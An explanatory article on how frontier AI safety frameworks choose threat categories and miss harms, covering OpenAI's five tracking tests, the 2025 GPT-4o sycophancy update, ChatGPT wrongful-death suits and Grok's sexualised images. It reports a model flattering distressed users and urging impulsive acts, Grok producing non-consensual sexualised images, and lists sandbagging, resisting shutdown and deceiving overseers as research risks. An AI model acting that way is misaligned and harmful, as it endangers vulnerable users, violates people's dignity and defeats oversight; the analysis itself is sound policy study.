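# Why listed threat categories in frontier AI safety frameworks miss real harms

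## What frontier safety frameworks list and how a list can fall short

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company explains how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and four more have joined them since. Twelve had published one by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union have since made rules that refer to them, so people outside the companies now have a reason to care about the exact wording.

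The frameworks have different titles, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but all twelve companies name a few kinds of danger. Each company's list largely determines what it tests for and what it promises to do about the results.

### From a category to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the usual order of first naming threat categories, or kinds of danger, and then writing a threat model for each. It has three categories, including biological and chemical weapons, which OpenAI calls Tracked Categories because it measures them at every release the policy covers. A threat model describes who or what could cause the harm, by which steps and with what result. In biology, one worry is a non-state terrorist with only basic technical training who wants to make a known biological agent.

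OpenAI uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must add stronger protection. A model crosses the High threshold in biology if it gives such a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning substantial help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI runs evaluations, or tests, to find out whether a new model has that ability. If it does, OpenAI must add safeguards against misuse and tighten security to prevent theft of the model before releasing it. A higher threshold, Critical, covers models that could help an expert develop a novel biological agent, or complete the whole process of making one without a human. If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

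Crossing a threshold can add substantial computing overhead. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required automated monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that the model did meet the threshold.

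None of this starts automatically for a danger outside the list, so the choice of categories matters more than any later step. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google tests its models against a set of capability levels and treats a model that reaches none of them as an acceptable risk to develop further and release. The stated reason is that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to severe scenarios. That conclusion holds only if the tests measure ability correctly and the levels cover every serious way the model could do harm. A good evaluation team can make the tests accurate but can't supply a missing level, because Google designs the tests around "the specific threats and risk scenarios" that its threat modelling has already identified.

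Mistakes later in the process also tend to get noticed. Outside experts can read the text and object if a company sets a threshold too high, and somebody will probably break a weak safeguard. But a harm left off the list produces no test result, so the paperwork for a model with an unlisted danger looks the same as that for a safe one.

Several companies leave room to look for risks beyond those they list. Google draws on internal risk taxonomies and outside research, and says it will keep assessing whether to add other domains. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* provides for workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes, and for new tests if they find any. OpenAI has a lower tier of Research Categories, which it studies but has not yet set thresholds for. But in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored most of the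 twelve companies near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Those scores predate the 2026 versions from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

A company may still address harms that its framework does not list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers readers to a separate Usage Policy and to research on societal impacts for concerns short of catastrophe, and Google points to its wider responsibility practices. A company may well build a filter or assign a research team for an unlisted harm, but it does not fix a threshold in advance or publicly promise what it will do when a model crosses it.

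### What five companies name

The table lists the threat categories in five large developers' frameworks, with the date of each framework version. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Policy and date | Threat categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
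| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons (separate thresholds for non-novel and novel ones); misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development in key domains |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control |
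| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as METR summarised it in December 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |

All five companies name chemical and biological weapons and all but Anthropic name cyberattack, while only Google gives manipulation a category of its own.

OpenAI's policy is the oldest of those that carry their own date. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the policy because it had concluded that it needed a broader approach. But its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its November models, still has the same three Tracked Categories.

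The frameworks agree less than the table suggests, particularly on dangers that come from the AI system itself. "AI self-improvement" concerns a model that speeds up AI research, possibly faster than people can oversee. "Misalignment" concerns a model that acts on aims its developers did not intend, and "loss of control" is the point at which people can no longer reliably direct or stop it. These categories overlap but lead to different tests, and two companies can measure different abilities for what sounds like the same danger. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on whether a model could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Google's corresponding level is based on stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances.

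The same company may also keep different lists for different readers. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European rules. That framework covers harmful manipulation, which is absent from the company's Tracked Categories, as well as loss of control, cyber offence and CBRN. Similarly, none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns cyberattack, although METR recorded cyber operations among the threats that an earlier version covered. Yet in a proposal for legislation published in June, Anthropic (2026) includes offensive cyber operations among the four risk categories that developers should have to test for. These mismatches do not prove that either company overlooked anything, but they make it hard to treat any single list as a company's full view of what could go wrong.

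A few developers list different kinds of harm. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, includes child sexual exploitation and illegal discriminatory outcomes in its policy, according to METR, and the chipmaker NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination at scale. So the five companies in the table chose to concentrate on catastrophe, although the format allows them to list other harms.

The lists also change. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* shows four versions since May 2024. Meta added loss of control to its framework in 2026.

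### Hazards, closed lists and catch-all clauses

Safety engineers and lawyers have terms for this problem, and a simple example is enough to explain it: a couple has a small child coming to stay for the weekend.

A hazard is a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. In the couple's house, the bleach under the sink and the steep staircase are hazards. Hazard identification means listing what could go wrong before asking how likely or how bad each thing is, as the couple do when they walk through the rooms with a notepad. Completeness is the share of the hazards present that they identify. If the house has ten hazards and the couple note seven, completeness is 70%.

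The couple do not know that there are ten. Somebody has to establish the true number another way, perhaps with a slower and more thorough search, before anyone can work out the share. Nobody has such a count for a frontier AI model, so a company can report how its models did on every item of its list and still be unable to measure how much the list leaves out.

Suppose a couple tell a babysitter to keep their daughter away from the stairs, the oven and the bleach. This is a closed list, which applies only to the items it names. If they add "and anything else that could hurt her", that is a catch-all clause, which covers anything that fits a general description, named or not. The closed list is easy to follow, and everyone can agree afterwards on whether the babysitter followed it. The catch-all clause covers the open window that the couple forgot, but the babysitter has to guess what else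 counts, and a nervous one may keep the child away from harmless things too.

Frontier safety frameworks are closer to a closed list than an open one. Their thresholds, and the duties that follow, apply to named categories. The provisions about watching for further risks require a company at most to look for them, and then perhaps to test for what it finds or revise the list. They do not require it to treat an unnamed danger as if it were already on the list.

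### Four kinds of gap

A list can fail to help prevent a harm in several ways, and the remedy depends on how it failed. The four categories of failure below are this reference's own, not a standard classification, and the companies do not use them.

A list may omit a harm because nobody thought of it. The couple never notice the small round battery in the television remote. This is a failure of hazard identification, so stricter thresholds or better safeguards for the listed items would not help. The couple need a better search, or a rule broad enough to cover things they have not found.

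A company may instead have considered the harm and left it out. That can be reasonable, because attention and money are limited and a list that includes every minor harm makes the serious ones easier to overlook. OpenAI applies five criteria before it tracks a risk, and Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it ranks highest. For example, OpenAI names nuclear and radiological threats as something AI might make easier, but places them among its Research Categories rather than its Tracked Categories. Because that decision is public, people who disagree can challenge it. Searching for more harms wouldn't settle such a dispute, which is about how severe or well understood a danger must be before it is listed, and who lives with the harms that are left out.

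A listed harm can also arrive by a route the threat model did not cover. The couple lock the cupboard that holds the bleach but leave a mop bucket of it in the hall. Google derives its main thresholds from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and it defines misuse as the work of threat actors, people who use a released or stolen model to do damage. The same damage can come by an obscure route, or by one that involves no malicious person. Google covers some of these routes separately, under misalignment. Still, the word "cyber" in the table shows only that a company tests for some of the ways a model could contribute to a cyberattack. To close this kind of gap, the company has to widen the threat model, and usually the tests and safeguards too. Adding categories does not help, because the relevant one is already listed.

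A company may also add a category only after the harm has happened. OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories periodically and when it learns "significant new information", which would include an accident. Older high-risk industries developed much of their safety practice by learning from accidents, and a category added late still protects people from later harm. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI companies can rely on the same method, because some AI harms could be irreversible or global. OpenAI accepts at least part of this argument, acknowledging that new kinds of severe risk may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

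These gaps can overlap. If a harm was added to the list only after an accident, either nobody had thought of it before or somebody had considered it and left it out. Outsiders often cannot tell which, because the final list does not show what the company considered and rejected. OpenAI's Research Categories and the outcomes that Meta marks for further investigation are partial exceptions. They carry fewer duties than the main categories, but they show that the company was aware of the danger, and roughly when.

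## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its five tests for a tracked risk

OpenAI has published its list of threat categories and its rules for choosing them, and it has revised the list once. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* appeared on 18 December 2023, and Version 2 replaced it on 15 April 2025. Comparing the two versions shows which dangers the company considered and then left out.

### What OpenAI tracked in 2023

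The beta had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy (a model's ability to act and acquire resources with little human direction). OpenAI planned to rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and continue developing one only if the risk was high or lower.

OpenAI described the categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and wrote that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It therefore added a workstream for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks nobody had yet identified. The Preparedness team, which ran the framework's tests, was to watch for such risks and argue for adding them to the list. The team would report monthly to OpenAI's leadership, its board and its Safety Advisory Group, an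 internal panel that reviews evidence about severe risks.

A sample scorecard in the beta shows how awkward that job is. Below the four named categories is a row for unknown unknowns, rated "low". The scorecard was only an illustration and didn't rate a real model, but it is hard to see what evidence could support that rating. A team can rate cybersecurity risk as low because a model fails hacking tests, whereas a low rating for unknown risks might mean only that the team has not found any.

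In version 2, OpenAI based its framework on the belief that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. It now chooses categories through what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research and on advice from outside experts, industry bodies and governments. But its account of that process includes no separate workstream for unknown risks and makes no team responsible for finding them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its original preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

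The table shows what happened to each part of the 2023 list.

| Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category |
| Chemical and biological threats | Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Research Category |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category; long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories |
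| Unknown unknowns | Periodic review of the list |

### The five tests

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents these criteria as a way to identify the risks OpenAI should prepare for in advance. A risk must meet all five, so one that clearly meets four can still be left off the list.

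A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm. This test excludes vague fears, such as a feeling that AI will somehow make society fall apart, until somebody can describe the steps. It also excludes every danger that nobody has thought of. OpenAI could hardly do without the test, because it can't write a threshold for a danger it can't describe. But this means the five tests only sort risks that people have already found, so people have to find new risks some other way.

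To be measurable, a risk needs evaluations that closely track its potential for severe harm. The list of tracked risks therefore depends on which tests exist. If two dangers were equally grave but researchers had a good test for only one, OpenAI would track only that one.

The harms most likely to fail here depend on how many people use a model and what they do with it. An evaluation can show whether a model writes a convincing false news story, but it can't easily show how an election changes when millions of people read such stories, partly because that also depends on newspapers, social media companies and voters.

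Measurement also narrows what OpenAI looks for within a category it tracks. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it uses the results as indicators for both. A model unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology could in principle get too little scrutiny.

There is still a good reason to require that a risk be measurable. If OpenAI promised to act once a model became "dangerously manipulative" but had no way to measure that, it could always claim that the model had not reached that point, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. The drawback is that a danger may stay untracked because nobody has built a test for it, which in turn means that nobody builds one. OpenAI's Research Categories are partly an attempt to solve this problem.

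OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A chemical release that could kill at most 400 people and a cyberattack that could cost at most $50 billion would both fall below this threshold. Harm to individual distressed users falls far below it, however serious each case is. OpenAI deliberately set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers many lesser harms. For its legal duties, OpenAI uses a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

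"Net new" means that nobody could bring about the outcome with only the tools of, for example, 2021, and no frontier AI. Email fraud fails this test because criminals were using it to trick people out of their savings long before chatbots existed. A harm like this can grow a great deal without qualifying, since the outcome is still not new even if AI makes the fraud somewhat cheaper to commit and the number of victims doubles.

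The test is looser than its name suggests, though, because an outcome also counts as new if nobody could previously have achieved it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The fraud might pass if it were described as one person sending ten million individually researched letters for a few hundred dollars. OpenAI's own categories depend on this flexibility. Its High threshold in biology concerns known weapons, and the new part is that a novice could make one. In cybersecurity, its High threshold covers automation that increases the volume of existing kinds of attack. So whether a danger counts as new or only as a more common version of an old one depends partly on how OpenAI describes it, and the company gives no rule for choosing the description.

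The fixed 2021 baseline does prevent a company from evading the test by comparing each model only with the one before it and concluding each time that little has changed.

The remaining test is that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it immediately or that it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. This excludes slow harms that people could still correct, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news. A company can wait for evidence if there is time to notice a problem and respond, but it can't reverse a pandemic. AI self-improvement passes because OpenAI thinks a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and potentially impossible to remedy.

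But the reasoning assumes that somebody is watching the slow harms and will act in time. People may get used to a small change each year until the total is very hard to undo. OpenAI doesn't explain when it would call such a harm irremediable, or who would decide.

### Why persuasion left the list

Persuasion is the only category in the beta that OpenAI moved out of the framework. At the lowest of the 2023 levels, a model's text was about as convincing as a low-quality article. A medium model could match typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. A high model could match a "country-wide change agent", in OpenAI's words, and dramatically affect elections. A critical model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, which OpenAI wrote would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets.

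The tests it outlined were more modest. In one, researchers would test whether long conversations with a digital "friend" changed people's political beliefs more if the friend was a model rather than a real person. In others, they would measure whether a model's writing increased donations to a charity, or whether its phishing emails got employees to give away their login details.

When OpenAI removed the category, its recent models had already reached medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). At the next level, the beta framework would have required OpenAI to hold back a model until safeguards brought the risk back down, a situation the company had worked through as an example in 2023. That requirement might soon have applied, but the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to escape it.

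OpenAI said it made the change because it believes many of the challenges of AI persuasion need systemic or society-wide solutions, and because persuasion risks do not meet its criteria, which include the definition of severe harm. It did not explain which of the five tests persuasion fails. Propaganda might fail the last test because its effects are slow and partly reversible, and it is also not new. Persuasion is also hard to measure, since researchers can infer little from a rise in charitable donations about whether a model could swing an election.

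OpenAI now deals with persuasion through other policies. Its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and the company restricts their use for political campaigning and lobbying. It also investigates influence operations, which are secret attempts by governments or groups to sway the public, and supports technical standards and state laws on labelling where content came from. Some of this work is clearly active, since OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a post from 8 October 2026 on disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations. However, investigations of misuse begin only after people have access to a model, and none of these measures, as OpenAI describes them, commits it to delay a model that proves extremely persuasive.

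The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". Mowshowitz agrees that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but denies that this removes the company's responsibility, and points to the critical level in the framework's beta version. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would be very different from one that just makes op-eds easier to produce.

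That objection seems right about the extreme case. OpenAI's reasons fit ordinary propaganda well, but a model at the old critical level could plausibly cause severe harm that is both new and hard to reverse. OpenAI could have tracked the extreme case separately, as it did with model autonomy when it tracked self-improvement and moved the rest to Research Categories. If persuasion was too hard to measure, OpenAI could have made it a Research Category too, since that tier is for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's own o3 model recommended at least this much, though a model's opinion of its maker's policy is weak evidence.

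Other readers liked the new framework better. Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts disagreed about the changes, and that several commended OpenAI for voluntarily releasing the update. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found version 2 clearly better than the beta, with a more sensible structure and much more attention to misaligned models inside the company. It also called the framework underspecified and "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment. The praise was for the framework as a whole, so a reader could agree with it and still regret the removal of persuasion.

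A version of the persuasion category has since returned in OpenAI's legal paperwork. Its Frontier Governance Framework lists "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and also appears in the European code. The framework sets out three capability tiers for each of its other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory because the area is so new, which is a little odd given that it wrote four levels for persuasion in 2023. It also suggests that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it.

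### What the Research Categories add

Research Categories are capabilities that fail at least one of the five tests but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. There are five:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging means performing differently on a safety or capability test than in real use, for instance by deliberately doing badly.
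- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, make copies of itself and resist shutdown.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in safety code.
- Nuclear and radiological capability is the ability to help someone create or obtain such weapons.

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for these areas and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend changes to the framework.

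Nuclear weapons show how a grave danger can end up in this tier. OpenAI notes that a builder would need fissile material and specialised equipment, so good advice from a chatbot would not be enough. This is a fairly strong argument that AI could make only a limited difference. OpenAI also argues that it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting, because much of the necessary knowledge is classified. But that limit on testing doesn't show that a model is harmless. In the meantime, the company trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, tests those refusals, and plans to consult US national security officials about how to assess the risk.

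The Research Categories weaken the charge that OpenAI works from a closed list. OpenAI uses them to record dangers that no one can yet measure well, and it can later make those dangers Tracked Categories. That is the potential response it lists for autonomous replication. Some Research Categories can also affect decisions now. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches the High or Critical threshold in a Tracked Category.

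That last link is limited, though, because the report depends on the model first crossing a threshold in one of the three tracked areas. The Research Categories are also another list of named risks. A danger nobody has thought of is missing from both lists, and so is persuasion, which OpenAI knew about and had already rated. No Research Category had become a Tracked Category by November 2026, when OpenAI was still assessing the same three.

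### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached that level before OpenAI had made the update. OpenAI warned about the model on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), then released it on 3 September under the existing framework, with stronger safeguards (*Safety overview*, 2026).

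OpenAI announced a rewrite between those dates. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already working on it by 18 August because models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that had been largely hypothetical in 2023. The announcement also came after another unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

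The new version does not seem to have appeared yet. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for safety practices during training. No new Preparedness Framework appeared on its safety news page between 7 October and 9 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the GPT-6.2 safety report that still use the version 2 thresholds: Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and, for Astra alone, High for self-improvement.

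OpenAI's statements about the rewrite mostly concern safeguards. OpenAI wants to bring monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and release, and to take better account of the environments in which its models operate. This could make the company much better at containing a model during training. But OpenAI has not announced a new category, a change to the five tests or a return of the search for unknown unknowns.

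## Harm to chatbot users and to people in generated images

Nine days after OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it began releasing an update that made ChatGPT agree with users far too readily. The framework's Tracked Categories, which cover weapons, hacking and self-improvement, did not apply to this problem. At the end of the same year, people began using Grok, a model from xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. METR's summary of xAI's framework does not mention that harm either. Both companies did, however, have other policies against what happened.

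### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's main model, and 500 million people used the chatbot each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The fault in the update came from its training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reward correct or safe answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

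People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports the company's early assessment that a new training signal based on these ratings and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If someone wrote that their colleagues were plotting against them, such a model might praise them for seeing through the plot.

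Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. It checked for cyberattack and biological weapons risks only in models that might be at the frontier.

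None of these tests measured sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model copies the user's mood, but the release process did not yet include their work.

OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk with each new model before launch, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the cause, and several were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague impression against good test results and happy users and chose to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

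OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acted quickly, but people had already been using the update for several days.

OpenAI had known about this kind of danger for some time. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its safety report on the model, has a section on emotional reliance. Testers had used language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, and OpenAI said it intended to study the matter further. Its Model Spec also discouraged sycophancy, and had "an entire section" on the subject, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025). But OpenAI had no test for the hazard and no rule that a bad result would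 stop the release.

### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious distress when they use ChatGPT. The table combines the shares in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) with the 800 million weekly users reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

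| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows would give too high a total, because one person can show more than one of these signs. The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to find more of the real cases, and when a condition is rare, even a small error rate can distort the estimate. If its system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users for psychosis or mania, that would produce 400,000 false cases, most of the number in the first row. The system could also miss people who hide their distress.

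More importantly, these are counts of people in distress, not people ChatGPT has harmed. Many would have been just as unwell without it, and some may have sought help because it suggested doing so. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how often ChatGPT made someone worse than they would otherwise have been, which they can't work out from a weekly share. But the figures roughly indicate how many vulnerable people a bad update can reach within days.

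### The lawsuits over deaths

The best-known case is Raine v. OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In October they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on conversations about self-harm in the months before Adam's death (Ostrovsky, 2025).

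OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November court filing, it called the death a tragedy but argued that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before using the chatbot and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

Adam died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it can't have contributed. His parents' complaint is about how GPT-4o behaved over months of ordinary use. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. It also wrote that the classifier it used to detect dangerous content sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block it.

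Many more suits followed Raine, and in February 2026 a California court grouped it with eleven others as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). There were 33 cases by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some suits concern harms other than death. For example, two plaintiffs who sued in October say months of conversation with ChatGPT led them into psychosis, and their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) expect those suits to join the group.

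A central dispute in the California cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from those rules. The families reply that OpenAI designed it to encourage emotional intimacy at the expense of safety, and that this design is a defect.

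In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed in October. Those eight mainly accuse the company of promising safety it did not deliver, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). All of these claims remain allegations, and even a victory for the families would settle only whether OpenAI broke the law, not what belongs in a voluntary safety framework.

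### The five tests applied to vulnerable users

OpenAI's own criteria for a Tracked Category offer a better way to judge that.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | OpenAI has described how an overly agreeable model could worsen mental-health problems |
| Measurable | Arguable | Tests can count bad replies but not the injuries that follow |
| Severe | Arguable | Each case affects one person or one family, but the total could be large |
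| Net new | Arguable | The harms are old, but their scale and cost may be new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably fails | Reliance builds slowly, and OpenAI can retrain or withdraw a model |

In April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. By October it had built sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each area in its distress estimates and had asked clinicians to judge many of the model's replies. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ on what a good reply is. The tests also assess only the model's replies, not what happens to the user afterward. But OpenAI's biology tests have the same limit, since they measure whether a model gives useful advice and not whether anyone goes on to build a weapon.

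Severity is the hardest to settle. OpenAI's definition requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, but they need not happen in one event. Suppose ChatGPT seriously worsened the condition of 1% of the 560,000 people who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That would be 5,600 people, enough to meet that threshold if a psychotic episode counts as a grave injury. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it could be far smaller. ChatGPT may also have saved some people's lives, and a fair account would have to include them.

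There is a reasonable argument against adding up scattered cases like this. A product with 800 million users will hurt thousands of people through almost any flaw, including bad medical advice, and a framework that tracked every such flaw would no longer concentrate on catastrophes. But each family's loss is just as great when the deaths happen separately. The rule OpenAI wrote for its legal duties counts deaths "in a single incident", so thousands of separate suicides would never qualify.

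As for the net-new test, vulnerable people could already find bad advice and unhealthy company on the internet in 2021, but not a single conversational partner that hundreds of millions of people used and that one company could change for all of them over a weekend. OpenAI's wording is flexible about scale and cost, so someone who wanted to include this harm in the framework probably could.

The last test is the clearest obstacle. A death is irreversible, but dependence on a chatbot usually develops over weeks or months, and OpenAI showed in April that it could withdraw a bad version within a few days. Mowshowitz concluded that this test was the only technical explanation for leaving persuasion out. It would exclude emotional reliance for much the same reason. The test is weak because fixing or withdrawing a model does not help someone who has already died.

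### Sexualised images made with Grok

The second harm was much easier to see. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had built Grok into the social network X. In late December 2025, people began replying to other users' photographs and asking Grok to show the person in a bikini or underwear. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, often under the original photograph, where the person in it and people they knew could find them.

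The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's output on X that the model had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The images alone don't show how many of the adults were real people who had not consented, so the number of victims is less certain than the number of images.

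Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and California's attorney general announced one into xAI two days later. The European Commission began proceedings on 26 January. By then xAI had restricted image-making on X to paying subscribers, and X had announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

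At the time, xAI's framework covered malicious use and loss of control. The examples of malicious use in METR's summary are CBRN and cyber weapons. Using AI to create a nude image of a classmate from a photograph is also malicious use in the ordinary sense, but a broad category does little to address that harm if the threat models under it concern terrorists and hackers.

These images would also have failed OpenAI's five tests, mainly on severity, since OpenAI's definition does not count humiliation. Measurement would have been easy and required no secret knowledge or new science. A tester could have uploaded photographs of consenting adults, asked Grok to undress them, and counted how often it complied. Cohere's framework names child sexual exploitation, which is evidence that a developer can include this kind of harm.

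### Whether other policies covered these harms

A defender of the frameworks can reply that a policy should not be faulted for leaving out harms it was not written to cover, and that OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework for new risks of severe harm. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, compared the policy with a large catalogue of AI risks and found that it calls for evaluating only a small minority of them. The defender could accept that finding and point out that OpenAI also has a Model Spec, usage policies and ordinary safety tests.

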